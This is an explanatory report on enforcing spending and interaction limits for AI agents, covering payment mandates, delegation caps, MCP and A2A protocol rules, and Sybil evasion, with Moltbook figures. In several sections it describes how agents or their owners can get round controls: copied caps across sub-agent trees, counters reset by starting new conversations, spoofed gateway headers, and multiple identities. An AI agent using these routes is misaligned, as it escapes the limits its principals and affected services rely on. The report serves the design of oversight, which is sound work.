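A payment network can enforce a dollar limit much more easily than the rest of an instruction, because software can check whether a hotel costs less than $200 but not whether it is really nice. American Express plans to protect customers from charges caused by agent error, but under terms quoted by ABC Money, claims may fail if the customer's intent was "subjective or non-verifiable", with "best" and "really nice" as examples.

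A limit on total spending over time is also harder to enforce than a limit on one payment. EMVCo, which manages the specifications behind chip cards, released a draft framework for this problem in September 2026. According to the draft, recurring purchases and cumulative budgets may need a shared "state", a current record that all the companies in a payment can consult. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) points out that merchants, issuers and networks do not currently exchange what the consumer authorised as a matter of routine. Without a shared record, each company can count only the payments it handles itself. A user who gives an agent a Visa token, a Mastercard token and a stablecoin wallet, each with a $100 limit, has in effect set a $300 limit.

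Stablecoins are digital tokens whose issuers try to keep them at the value of a currency, usually the dollar. x402 is a standard for paying with them over the web, named after the web's long-unused error code 402, "payment required". A server answers a request with a price, and the agent's software repeats the request with a signed payment attached. x402 suits very small purchases, such as a database query priced at a fraction of a cent, which would cost too much to process by card.

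Nothing in the x402 exchange requires a budget. The simplest cap is the agent's wallet balance, which works without anybody's cooperation but fails if the wallet refills automatically. The other option is to combine x402 with AP2's mandates. AP2 works with any means of payment, and its published samples include an x402 purchase made while the user is away, though its documentation describes closer alignment between the two as future work. A card issuer can refund a disputed charge, but no issuing bank can reverse a completed stablecoin transfer, so the limit has to work before the transfer.

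The companies are trying to make these schemes compatible. A FIDO Alliance working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is writing specifications for agent-initiated commerce, starting from contributions by Google and Mastercard. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 is the standard for defining and communicating consent, and that Verifiable Intent, a companion standard, represents that consent as evidence. If the networks adopt both, a wallet and a bank could at least interpret a limit the same way.

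### Copied caps and split caps

A spending cap that works for one agent can fail when that agent delegates. Suppose an agent may spend up to $100 a day. It creates ten sub-agents, each of those creates ten more, and each of those creates another ten, which makes a tree of 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 agents. If the software copies the cap to every new agent, the tree may spend 1,111 × $100 = $111,100 a day, and one more layer of delegation raises the total to $1,111,100. If the software splits the cap among the agents instead, the whole tree may still spend only $100 a day.

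The amount an agent keeps for itself plus everything it hands to its sub-agents must not exceed its own limit. Checking only that no sub-agent has a higher limit than the agent that created it is not enough, because an agent that copies its $100 limit to each sub-agent passes that check at every step, even as the total grows.

Splitting an allowance can leave the money with agents that don't need it. If each agent divides its whole allowance equally among its ten sub-agents, the thousand agents at the bottom have ten cents each. One that needs $5 to finish its job won't have enough, even if the others need nothing.

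A shared balance solves this by letting any agent in the tree draw on the same $100. Like the ledger in *The Irreversibility Budget*, the record must subtract the money before it approves the payment. Otherwise two agents could both see that $100 remains and spend it. But every agent then depends on one record being available, and a single faulty agent can use up the balance, as with the pool of API credits.

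AP2 leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another out of its current scope, but its rules suggest what would happen in the example. A sub-agent can't use a copied mandate without the first agent's private key. If all the sub-agents send their purchases back through the first agent, they share one mandate, and its running total can limit them to $100. If each sub-agent gets its own mandate, each has its own total, and the tree can again spend $111,100 even though every payment passes its checks. The user would have to approve all 1,111 mandates, but this is a weak safeguard because AP2 allows one approval request to carry several mandates. The software that prepares the request therefore has to split the cap. An owner can still avoid the sum rule by setting up independent identities, because the rule covers only agents that the software knows are related.

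Even a daily cap takes some care to express in AP2. A Payment Mandate can limit how often it is used, the number of payments, and the total budget. But a "daily" frequency with a $100 maximum allows one payment a day of up to $100, so an agent that spends $3 in the morning can't buy anything else until the next day. To allow many small payments adding up to $100 a day, the user could sign a new mandate each day with a $100 total budget that expires at midnight.

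### When the principal changes the limit

A limit can also go out of date while an agent is working. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical company that authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 and sends it to an online marketplace to negotiate for server hardware. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days. Meanwhile, the person responsible realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it in the company's access management system. Because the agent checked its authority only at the start, it closes a deal above $10,000, and the company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

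The immediate remedy is for the agent to recheck its limit just before it commits, because a limit confirmed an hour earlier may have changed. The check adds almost no overhead, and it also catches cases in which the company has withdrawn the agent's authority altogether.

Signed mandates don't solve the problem by themselves. If the company had signed an open mandate for $20,000, changing its internal system would not have changed the mandate, and a credential provider that checked a $15,000 purchase against it would have approved. AP2 recommends, but doesn't require, the shortest expiry that allows the agent to finish its task. With a one-hour expiry, the agent would have had to return for a new signature during the negotiation, and the company might have spotted its mistake. But a person would have had to renew the mandate dozens of times over several days, which defeats much of the purpose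 of delegating.

Alternatively, the company that approves a payment could look up the current limit at that moment. A limit stored in a card network could work this way. EMVCo's draft proposes something similar, called Intent Services, which would let the companies involved register, retrieve and manage a consumer's instructions before, during and after a transaction. A lower limit would then take effect at the next payment, if the register was up to date and every company checked it.

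Reid and colleagues also propose clearance periods, a cooling-off time between the deal and its completion in which the principal can intervene. Unlike a trading halt, a clearance period applies to every deal and needs no trigger, which matters when there is no agreed way to measure trouble. It would have given the company in the example time to notice a $15,000 order and cancel it.

The drawback is that good deals are delayed too. The seller has to hold its stock and may put off orders to its own suppliers until the period ends. That is tolerable for servers that take a week to ship, but it makes little sense for a database query that the buyer uses at once. A stablecoin payment would also have to sit with a third party until the period expired.

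A clearance period also works only if someone reviews the purchases. If each of the 1,111 agents in the delegation example made one purchase, reviewing them at two minutes each would take a person 37 hours. Reid and colleagues suggest human review only for purchases above a set value, which would shorten the queue but let many small purchases through unreviewed. They also suggest having both agents issue a structured statement of the terms before they commit. Software could compare the two statements and pass only the mismatches to a person. This would catch an error such as a buyer's agent ordering ten servers while the seller's agent records a hundred. It would miss the stale limit, because both agents in that example agreed on the terms.

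### Speed, free actions and crowds

A payment cap limits how much one principal can lose if it is enforced at each payment and covers the agent, all its sub-agents at every level, and all their means of payment. It has much less effect on what the agents do to others.

A spending cap doesn't limit how fast an agent buys. An agent with $100 can make one purchase or a thousand ten-cent purchases in the same minute, and the thousand purchases put more load on the seller's systems. AP2's frequency setting is too coarse to help, since its shortest fixed interval is a day and the only faster setting is "on demand". Such bursts are cheap over x402, where a payment can be a few cents. A seller can protect its own server with a rate limit like those model providers use, but the buyer's cap does very little to help.

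Many actions cost an agent nothing beyond its model bill. It can ask five hundred suppliers for quotes, hold restaurant tables it will never use, or repeat a false claim to every agent it meets. These actions never reach a wallet or card network, because there is no payment to approve. The compute cap eventually limits them, but messages are so cheap that a modest budget pays for a great many.

The largest gap in spending caps and payment mandates, which rate limits share, is that the agents of many principals may all do the same thing. If 10,000 people each authorise an agent to buy the same sneakers for up to $200, and the shoes go on sale at $199, the merchant could receive orders worth nearly $2 million within seconds, even though every mandate is valid and every buyer is within budget. Whether this feeds a cascade depends on the instruction. AP2's documentation gives "buy these shoes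 for me when the price drops below $100" as a typical request, and many agents with that instruction would tend to slow a falling price, because they buy as it drops. In Reid and colleagues' example, agents all switch to the cheapest insurer, and their switching drives the cycle. Spending caps would be useless there, because every switch lowers what the customer pays.

Controlling a crowd of agents would require a limit on their combined spending. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) discuss a separate currency for AI agents, which people could buy with ordinary money to fund computation or actions in the real world. They value it mainly as partial insulation between fast agent markets and the rest of the economy, and they suggest some human oversight of the exchange. Limiting how much currency people could buy in an hour would, in principle, also limit what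 all agents together could spend in that hour. But someone would have to issue the currency and set the limit, and merchants would have to refuse ordinary cards from agents.

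## Can interaction limits written into agent protocols be enforced?

An interaction cap limits the messages, turns, tool calls or delegations between agents, so it can restrict free actions that a payment cap misses, such as asking five hundred suppliers for quotes. Agent protocols seem a natural place for such caps because agents from different companies already follow them, but only the people who run the software can enforce the caps. The current specifications leave most of the choices to these operators.

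### What the specifications require

Protocol specifications put requirements in capitals, following RFC 2119, Scott Bradner's 1997 memo on the wording of internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks one that an implementer may set aside for a good reason after weighing the consequences, and MAY marks an option. RFC 2119 reserves the capitals for cases where programs couldn't otherwise work together or where behaviour could cause harm, and it gives limiting retransmissions as an example of preventing harm. A MUST for interaction caps would therefore fit the convention well.

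The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) dates from 28 July 2026. The protocol connects a client, which is the software on the agent's side, to a server, which offers tools such as a database search. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) states that servers MUST rate limit calls to their tools, but it gives no number, unit of time or code for refusing a call. The table adds rules from *Cancellation* (2026), *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) and *Sampling* in the same specification, and from an optional MCP extension for long-running tasks.

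| Subject | Wording | What implementers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Servers MUST rate limit them | How many, over what period, and how to refuse |
| Timeouts | Implementations SHOULD set one for every request, plus a maximum that progress reports can't extend | The number of seconds |
| Cancelling over the web | Servers MUST treat a closed connection as cancellation and SHOULD stop work | How soon the work stops |
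| Cancelling in a local program | Clients MUST send a notice; servers SHOULD stop, but MAY ignore it if the request can't be cancelled | Which requests can't be cancelled |
| Asking the client for more information | Servers MAY ask again on each attempt | How many rounds to allow |
| Tool loops on the client's model | Both sides SHOULD limit iterations | The limit |
| Checking on a long task | Clients SHOULD keep to the interval that the server suggests | The interval, and what to do about clients that ignore it |

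Without a number, even the MUST requires very little. A server that allowed a million calls a second would satisfy it.

How a server refuses a call also matters. MCP's maintainers have reserved a range of error codes for the specification, and the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) assigns three of them, for a mismatched header, a missing client capability and an unsupported version. None covers rate limits, so a server that wants to refuse the hundredth call in a minute has to choose its own signal, such as error 429 over HTTP. If the server instead reports the refusal as a failed tool call, the client SHOULD pass the message to the language model so that it can correct itself and try again. That works for a mistyped date, but a model that receives "limit reached" may call again.

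A server can also keep an agent retrying in a loop. When the server needs more information, it returns a list of questions, and the client sends the original request again with the answers. The server may do this on every attempt, with no maximum. It can also return only a block of stored data, with no questions, in which case the client MAY retry immediately. The server could keep a signed count of rounds in that block, since clients MUST return it unchanged. But according to the specification, signing doesn't stop a client from using the same block twice, so a client could reset the count by resending the copy that reads "round 1". A simpler protection is for the client to stop retrying, which it can do at any time because servers MUST NOT assume that it will answer.

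The rules for sampling, a feature that lets a server use the client's language model, include a turn limit. Each response from the model may request another tool call, so the exchange can loop, and both sides SHOULD limit the number of iterations. The maintainers have deprecated sampling, though it will stay in the specification for at least twelve months. They advise developers to connect servers directly to a model provider instead. The loop will then run between the server and its provider, so the client cannot count the steps or show them to the user for approval.

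Agent2Agent (A2A), which the Linux Foundation has hosted since June 2025, reached version 1.0 in 2026, according to Tyk's *A2A protocol*. A copy of the specification published by General Intelligence Systems lists "rate limit exceeded" and a failed database connection as examples of system errors. Servers SHOULD return codes that distinguish temporary failures from permanent ones, and MAY include how long to wait. The example codes are general, such as 500 and 503, so a client may be unable to tell whether the other agent has crashed or is limiting its requests.

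Cancellation in A2A is conditional too. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* says that callers should expect no further updates on a cancelled task "if supported". One A2A software library, documented in pkg.go.dev's *a2a protocol*, has a separate error for tasks that can't be cancelled.

The same error code can also mean different things in different implementations. In that library, -32001 means that a task doesn't exist, but in KubeMQ's *Error Handling*, the documentation of a commercial gateway for A2A traffic, it means that the agent took too long to reply. A client built on the library could mistake the timeout for a missing task, create the task again and duplicate the work. MCP's maintainers moved one of their own codes away from -32001 when they reserved their range of codes.

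### Why some requirements enforce themselves

A protocol requirement is self-enforcing when breaking it stops communication. For example, every Model Context Protocol (MCP) request sent over HTTP gives its protocol version in both a header and the body. Under MCP's *Streamable HTTP*, servers MUST reject a request if the two differ, so a developer who gets this wrong finds out at once. But a server without a rate limit still exchanges messages normally, so nobody notices the omission until a flood of calls arrives. MCP's maintainers can't fine the server's operator or disconnect the server. At most they can call it non-conforming, which matters only if a customer's contract or a marketplace's rules require conformance.

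Enforcing an interaction cap requires interactions that can be counted, a party to count them, a party willing to refuse those over the cap, and a consequence for agents that ignore the refusal. A server can easily enforce a limit on its own tool calls because it sees every call, protects its capacity by refusing the excess, and doesn't execute the calls it refuses.

Turns in a conversation between agents are harder to count. A turn could be one message or a message and its reply, and two agents that count differently will disagree about when they have reached the limit. It is also unclear whether a resent message or a progress report counts as a turn. The limit is also weaker, because an agent that has reached its cap can stop replying, but the other agent can keep sending messages or start again.

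### Twenty turns, then a new conversation

Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent are haggling under a protocol that limits each conversation to 20 messages. Each agent takes three seconds to reply, and neither will accept the other's price, so they reach the cap after one minute and stop. But the buyer's agent still has its instruction to get the price down, so it opens a new conversation, and the count restarts. In an hour the two can exchange 1,200 messages in 60 conversations without breaking the protocol.

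A restart can break the loop if the agents keep no memory between conversations and try something different the second time. But they may repeat the same opening offers, in which case the cap has shortened each conversation without reducing the traffic. A restart also doesn't correct a false belief stored elsewhere. In the AI Village, the empty contact list was in a shared file system, so an agent starting a fresh conversation would have found it again.

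The same thing can happen between an agent and a tool. The July 2026 version of MCP removed protocol-level sessions, so a server that needs to link calls now issues a label, such as a shopping basket number. If the server counts calls per basket, a client can start a new count by creating another basket. Removing sessions weakens damping little, because a client could also have started a new count by opening a new session.

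A wider counter is harder to reset. Suppose the buyer is a company that runs five agents, all working on the same purchase with the same seller's agent, and each would open ten conversations a day. The cap is 20 turns in every case:

| What the cap counts | Turns allowed in a day | What restarts the count | What the counter has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each conversation | 5 × 10 × 20 = 1,000 | A new conversation | Nothing about the other side |
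| Each pair of agents, per day | 5 × 20 = 100 | A new agent, or the next day | A lasting identity for each agent |
| Each task | 20 | A new task label | A label that every agent passes on |
| Each principal, per day | 20 | A new identity for the owner, or the next day | Which agents belong to whom |

Counters that cover more agents stop more legitimate work. If the five agents were making five separate purchases, a cap of 20 turns for the whole company would leave them an average of four turns each. The seller could raise the cap to 100, but then one faulty agent could use all 100 turns, as with a shared budget.

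Pairs are also the wrong unit for a cap when the loop has more than two agents. Suppose agent A asks B for a quote, B asks C to check the stock, and C asks A to confirm the order, which leads A to ask B for another quote. If every request opens a new conversation, each conversation has only one message, so a cap of 20 per conversation is never reached. A cap of 20 per pair allows 20 rounds, or 60 messages. A cap of 20 per task stops the loop during the seventh round, but no agent can keep that count alone, because each sees only two of the three messages in a round.

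The count therefore has to travel with the work. Internet packets carry a similar safeguard, a number that each router lowers by one, discarding the packet when it reaches zero. MCP now documents conventions for passing on a trace, a label that monitoring software uses to link related calls, and a task counter could use it. However, an agent that doesn't copy the trace starts a new one. Ordinary code has to do the copying, because a language model may restate the request in its own words.

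A counter that drops with each delegation limits how deep a chain of delegation goes, but not how widely it branches. The tree of 1,111 agents that defeats a copied spending cap is only three steps deep, so a limit of three steps would allow all 1,110 delegations. A cap on total messages has to be split among sub-agents, as a budget does.

### Clients, servers and gateways

The client is the easiest place to count interactions, and it can count everything its agent does across all servers. A turn limit can be written into what Reid and colleagues call the "harness", the software that runs an agent's loop and turns the model's output into actions. The limit is ordinary code, so the model's output can't override it. But the agent's owner controls the harness and can remove the limit, so client limits protect well against faults but poorly against an owner who wants the traffic.

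A client-side timeout may also fail to stop the work, because the cancellation can arrive after the server has finished. MCP requires both sides to handle this case. For example, an agent that gives up on a slow hotel booking after 30 seconds and books another hotel may end up with two rooms.

A server can refuse calls whatever software the client runs, but it has access only to its own traffic, and its operator must decide which calls to count together. MCP clients SHOULD name themselves on each request, but they choose the name. It is safer to count calls by the credential the user or company logs in with, though a server that requires no login can't do this. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the July overhaul of MCP as shifting critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

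A gateway is a program that sits between clients and servers and passes on their messages. A company can run one for all its agents, or for all the tools it offers, and keep one set of counts. The July version made this easier by requiring requests over the web to carry the method and the tool's name in headers, which a gateway can read without opening the body. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, describes a rate limit per customer and tool as "a counter keyed on two headers". Before the change, it adds, a gateway had to parse the whole message, and in most cases the foundation had seen, nobody wrote such rules. The foundation has an interest in the new version, so its impression is weak evidence of how often servers ran without limits.

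A dishonest client can write a harmless tool's name in the header, where the gateway counts it, and call a different tool in the body. Servers on the new version are supposed to compare the two, but a client can claim to use an older version that doesn't require the comparison. According to a glossary by the gateway vendor Zuplo, the specification recommends that gateways that enforce policy on the headers reject those older versions. Companies have about a year to move to the new version, so a gateway that follows this advice now will turn away honest clients that haven't updated.

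A gateway also counts only what passes through it. A company can make its own agents use its gateway by blocking their other connections, as in the sandbox that Tomašev and colleagues propose. But when agents from different companies interact, each company has its own gateway and its own count. Gateways do set some numerical limits that the specifications omit. For example, KubeMQ's gateway has a default timeout of five minutes for an A2A request and a maximum of one hour.

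### Registries and conformance tests

A registry, a directory in which agents find tools and other agents, could list only those that keep to the limits. It wouldn't count interactions itself, but removal from the registry would be a penalty for violations, which the protocols lack. Removal would be slow, because the registry's operator would first have to learn of the violation from a complaint or a test, and it would have little effect on an agent whose counterparties already know its address.

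Conformance tests send software prescribed messages and check the responses. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) use them to grade software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build clients and servers. The official Ruby SDK reached version 1.0 with a 100% pass rate, according to the MCP blog. That result applies only to the library, and a developer can still use it to build a server that sets no limit on tool calls.

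A limit without a number is also nearly impossible to test. If a tester sends 1,000 calls and the server accepts them all, the limit may just be higher. If the server had to declare its limit as N calls a minute, the tester could send N + 1 calls in a minute and check whether the server rejected the last one.

The kits may be more useful as a place to put limits than as something to grade. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol report close to half a billion downloads a month for the main kits in their 2026 release post. Automated systems presumably make many of those downloads, so the number of developers is far smaller. Even so, a default limit in the kit, like the retry quota in Amazon's kit, would probably reach more developers than a sentence in the specification.

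### Should protocols set a common minimum?

The main argument for leaving numeric limits out of a protocol is that different uses need different limits. A coding agent may reasonably read several hundred files in an hour, while five payments in an hour could be a sign of trouble. A negotiation over server hardware can go on for days. A cap of 20 turns would cut off much of this work, and a cap of 10,000 would catch very little.

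A badly chosen cap would also take a long time to correct. MCP's next version is due on 30 March 2027, and the maintainers plan to publish every six months after that, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. Proposals must be final two and a half months before each release. If the March version set a cap too low, the next scheduled chance to correct it would come at the end of September, and by then many developers would probably have learned to ignore the cap.

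Voluntary caps also limit more conversations than their adoption rate suggests, because either agent can end a conversation. If 30% of agents have no cap and agents meet at random, only 9% of pairs (0.3 × 0.3) consist of two uncapped agents. This estimate is optimistic because agents don't meet at random. Agents built on a popular framework without a cap, for example, may mostly meet one another. The estimate also assumes that a capped agent won't accept a new conversation from the same counterpart.

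The case for a common minimum is strongest for agents with no prior relationship. Companies that work together can agree on limits by contract, but a customer's personal agent and an airline's agent have no contract covering turns. Without a common rule, neither agent can determine when the other will stop, how it will signal a refusal, or how long to wait before trying again.

A protocol can standardise those things and still let the parties choose the number. MCP already does this in places. In sampling, the server sets a maximum number of tokens for each answer, and the client MUST respect it. The extension for long tasks has a standard field for how long a task may last, but the server can set it to unlimited. A turn limit could follow the sampling rule. Each side would declare a maximum in a required field, the lower figure would apply, and a standard refusal code would include the time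 when the count resets.

Such a rule would give testers and gateways a number to check. It would still need a counter that covers more than one conversation, and the broadest counter in the table works only if whoever keeps it knows which agents share an owner.

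## Does a per-agent cap hold when one owner can run many agents?

A per-agent cap restrains an owner only if extra agents are hard to get. Suppose a ticket site lets each agent make 100 requests a day. An owner who wants to make 1,000 can register ten agents, and each will stay within the cap. Getting around a per-identity cap by operating many identities is called Sybil evasion. Splitting a cap among sub-agents doesn't prevent it, because the site has no record that the ten agents are related.

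### Why strangers can't prove that they are separate

John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) established the standard result on this problem. It showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can always pose as several, except under assumptions about resources and coordination that no large system meets. Douceur modeled computers that know one another only through messages, on a network that delivers every message. Assuming reliable delivery strengthens his conclusion, because real networks are less reliable and give an attacker more openings.

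Without an authority to vouch for newcomers, a computer can test them itself. The only direct proof that two identities have different owners is that together they complete a task one owner couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time that one computer needs for one. But the test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with 10,000 times that participant's computing power can pass as 10,000 identities. The tests must also be simultaneous, because otherwise an attacker can reuse the same machine for each one and add identities without limit.

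The other option is to accept any newcomer for whom enough existing members vouch. If 50 members must vouch, an attacker with 50 accepted identities can use them to approve any number of new ones. Even a weak attacker can get several identities accepted if honest members don't coordinate when they test newcomers. With 1,000 honest members, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of 50 and get 20 accepted. Any scheme that gives agents with good reputations a higher cap has this weakness, because a reputation is made up of other agents' endorsements.

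Douceur concludes that, to stop one party from posing as many, a system without an authority needs members with nearly equal resources, simultaneous tests of all members, and a rule that more members must vouch for a newcomer than are faulty. AI agents fail the first two conditions, because some run on a hobbyist's laptop and others in a data centre, and they join at different times. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, which covers 90 papers, found no general solution. The most common proposal was resource testing.

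Douceur's result allows for an authority, which can be implicit. His examples include internet addresses, which a central body ultimately allocates, and keys that a manufacturer builds into hardware. Online services that ask for a phone number or payment card rely on the phone company or bank in the same way. Douceur warns that an unrelated change can remove this kind of protection, as when a privacy feature for internet addresses undermined a storage system's way of telling computers apart.

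### The price of another identity

Whether owners evade a cap also depends on whether evasion is profitable. If a cap allows c actions per period, each worth v, and a new identity costs k, the identity pays for itself within one period when vc exceeds k. Suppose the cap is 100 actions a day and each action is worth $0.02 to the owner. An extra identity then earns $2 a day, so it recovers a $0.50 cost on the first day and a nonrefundable $30 deposit in 15 days.

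With a daily cap, how long an identity survives also matters. An identity that lasts T days is worth buying if vcT exceeds k. If the platform removes the extra agent after a week, the owner has earned $14 and lost $30.

Lowering the cap makes evasion less attractive but also restricts honest agents. At 10 actions a day, the extra identity earns $0.20 a day, so the owner needs 150 days to recover $30. A platform can shift most of that burden to evaders by lowering the cap only for new identities, since evaders keep needing new ones. Model providers' low starting limits have a similar effect.

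If one extra identity earns a profit, a hundred earn a hundred times as much while v stays the same. The owner therefore has reason to keep adding identities until the tickets sell out or people stop answering the messages. The condition doesn't show an owner's motive. The owner with the most to gain from extra identities may be an honest business whose ordinary work doesn't fit under the cap, and an owner who wants to damage a rival may accept a loss.

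### What the Moltbook figures show

When Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026, one person could easily register many agents. The site didn't limit how fast anyone could register them, and it had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI. On 31 January, the security company Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports 17,000 owners behind 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each.

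The average of 88 agents per owner is a weak estimate of how many agents people were running. According to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), only 184,909 agents ever posted or commented, about 12% of those registered. Dividing that number by 17,000 owners gives about 11 active agents per owner, though the two counts come from different datasets. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes linking an agent to a human operator as optional, so some of the 1.5 million agents may belong to people who aren't among the 17,000. The average could also be the same whether most owners had dozens of agents or a few had tens of thousands each.

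*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result. Of the 106,916 X accounts it found linked to Moltbook agents, all but eight controlled a single agent, and the paper concludes that the site had no bot farms. But it counted X accounts, and 71.1% of these had a default picture and no biography. Some probably belong to people who rarely use X. An owner who opened a new X account for every agent would leave the same pattern, so the data can't rule out bot farms.

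The comments contain stronger evidence of coordination. Li (2026) found in *The Moltbook Illusion* that four accounts wrote 32.4% of all comments in the dataset, almost all of them on 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li attributes the accounts to a single operator, but also reports that their comments were more varied than a typical account's, which counts against that explanation.

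Moltbook's instructions to agents had included a limit of 100 comments a day since 31 January, so the four accounts should have written at most 400 comments on 5 February. They wrote about 118,000, so the site evidently didn't enforce the limit on them. An owner can exceed an unenforced cap without extra identities.

A later cap had a much clearer effect. From 8 February, agents could make only 3 posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared the weeks before and after the change:

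| | Week before | Week after |
|---|---|---|
| New agents | 24,478 | 68,629 |
| First-day actions per new agent | 32.91 | 3.96 |
| First-day posts per new agent | 3.78 | 3.57 |
| All first-day actions (by multiplication) | about 806,000 | about 272,000 |
| All first-day posts (by multiplication) | about 93,000 | about 245,000 |

Actions per new agent fell by 88%, but total first-day actions fell by only 66% because far more agents joined. Total first-day posts rose to more than 2.5 times their earlier level. The per-agent cap didn't control the total, but the data doesn't show that owners registered agents to get around it, and the site may have been growing anyway.

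### Good reasons to run many agents

Running 88 agents isn't in itself a sign of abuse. A travel company with 300 clients might give each client a separate agent, and a software team might start dozens of agents in the morning and shut them down by lunch. Wiz interprets Moltbook's ratio as a sign of how new such sites are, and says it is probably not a flaw.

A limit on the number of agents would penalise these owners and encourage them to combine many jobs in one agent with access to everything, so a single mistake or hijacking could do more damage. It is better to let owners run as many agents as they like and count the agents' actions together. To do that, a platform has to know which agents share an owner and decide how much each owner may do, since equal allowances would make little sense for a hospital with 2,000 staff and a student with a laptop.

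### Tying agents to an owner

Reid and colleagues recommend identity infrastructure that binds each agent to a human principal, so that other agents can see when several agents share a principal. Some of the technical parts exist. Web Bot Auth lets an agent identify itself in the headers of its web requests. Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials let it present signed claims that a counterparty can check without contacting the agent's owner.

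A signature shows that the same agent has come back, but it doesn't show that two agents have different owners, since anybody can generate a thousand valid keys. Douceur made the same point about earlier research on electronic identity, which had concentrated on making identities lasting and hard to forge. Credentials help against Sybil evasion only when an issuer checks who is behind each one, as in the sandbox that Tomašev and colleagues propose.

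Proof of personhood is a stricter version for people. Each person gets at most one root credential, and all of their agents trace back to it, but they can run any number of agents. Reid and colleagues compare it to the checks websites already make using state documents, phone numbers or cards, and note that those checks don't scale easily. Companies need a different root, such as a registration number, and one person can own several companies. People can also lend or sell their credentials. In the cost condition, k is then the price at which somebody will part with a credential, which may be low where people are poor.

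Stolen credentials are also a problem for a per-principal cap. The open Moltbook database contained access tokens for all 1.5 million agents, and an attacker could use a valid token to act as the agent it belonged to, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out. The attacker could then use up other people's allowances, and the records would attribute the activity to the owners.

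The main privacy objection is that if an agent had to show the same identity everywhere, companies could combine its owner's purchases, medical questions and political reading into one file. A credential can avoid this by giving each service a different pseudonym for the owner, which stays the same on every visit. The ticket site could then count all of one person's agents without learning who the person is. But it couldn't combine its count with another site's, so the person would get a full allowance at each. Stopping a cascade that spreads over many sites would require linking the pseudonyms, which would let companies combine the person's records again.

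Identity checks also exclude people who have no passport, phone or bank account, or whose documents the issuer doesn't accept. Recognising several issuers would help many of them. If the issuers don't compare their lists, one person could obtain a credential from each. But with five issuers that person would get at most five allowances, while a site with no checks sets no limit. A service could also let all unverified agents share one pool of, say, 10,000 requests a day. Registering more agents wouldn't enlarge the pool, although an owner with most of the identities could use up most of it and leave little for honest users who can't or won't identify themselves.

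Instead of requiring credentials, a platform can look for agents that behave as if they had one owner. Reid and colleagues suggest this statistical detection, which online marketplaces use against fake reviews. However, agents with different owners may behave alike because they run the same software. Moltbook, for example, told every agent to fetch the same instruction file every 30 minutes and follow it step by step. Even the 12-second gaps between the four prolific accounts did not prove who ran them.

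### Deposits and charges for each action

The owner needs 15 days to earn back the $30 deposit if the platform keeps it. If the platform instead returns deposits to well-behaved agents, the owner loses only the interest, about $1.50 a year at 5%, which the extra identity in the example earns in a day.

A refundable deposit therefore deters evasion only if the platform catches evaders and keeps their money. Suppose an evader has a chance p of losing the deposit each day and replaces the agent after each loss. The expected gain is $2 − $30p a day, so evasion is unprofitable when p is above 1/15, or about 7%. Detecting evaders that often is hard, since the platform again has to work out which agents share an owner. An honest company with 500 agents would also have to set aside $15,000, and it would lose some of it whenever the platform mistook its agents for an evader's.

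A charge for each action works without any identity check. At $0.02 an action, 100 actions cost $2 whether one agent takes them or a hundred agents take one each, so extra identities bring no advantage. A small computation can replace the payment, as researchers proposed decades ago to deter email spam.

The drawback is that a charge filters out actions worth little to the sender, whether or not they do harm, and it prices out people with little money first. A charge of $0.02 per message barely affects a fraudster who makes $1 from each one, but it stops a volunteer group from sending reminders worth a cent each.

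Requiring computational work is a particularly weak deterrent for AI agents, because the work may be trivial for them. From 25 February, Moltbook asked agents to solve a maths puzzle before a new post became visible to everyone. Over the next week, the number of posts per day rose from 12,176 to 31,629, and the share that the site flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. The site loosened its rules on following other agents at the same time, so the puzzle may not have caused these increases, but there is no sign that it discouraged spammers.

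### The broker's duty in the stock market

Exchanges accept orders from member brokers and don't try to identify everybody who trades. The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010, makes each broker check the orders its customers send. Brokers had to comply from July 2011.

Some brokers had been letting customers trade under the broker's identifier without sending the orders through the broker's own systems. In the most extreme version, called "naked" access, nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange. The broker was legally responsible for all of this trading but might not know about it and could not control it. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720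 million.

The rule ended naked access by making brokers check each order before it enters the market. Brokers must block orders that would take a customer over a preset credit limit or that look like mistakes or duplicates. They must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them.

The limit applies to each customer's orders in total, which would matter for AI agents. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) says that a broker with separate control systems for different exchanges has to coordinate them. A customer therefore can't get a second limit from the same broker by sending orders to another exchange.

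The broker also sets each customer's limit individually, after looking into their business, finances and trading patterns, and must be prepared to justify it. A uniform cap would be too tight for a pension fund or too loose for a private investor.

The broker must keep control of the checks. It can use an outside company's software only if that company is independent of the customer. The broker alone must be able to adjust the financial limits during the day. Limits in an agent's own harness lack this protection.

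Sybil evasion could get around the rule because each broker adds up only the trading it lets through. A customer with accounts at ten brokers therefore has ten limits. But the customer has to pass ten sets of checks to open those accounts, so k is much higher than the cost of registering an agent on Moltbook.

### Who could check agents?

The nearest equivalents to a broker are companies that already stand between agents and the services they use:

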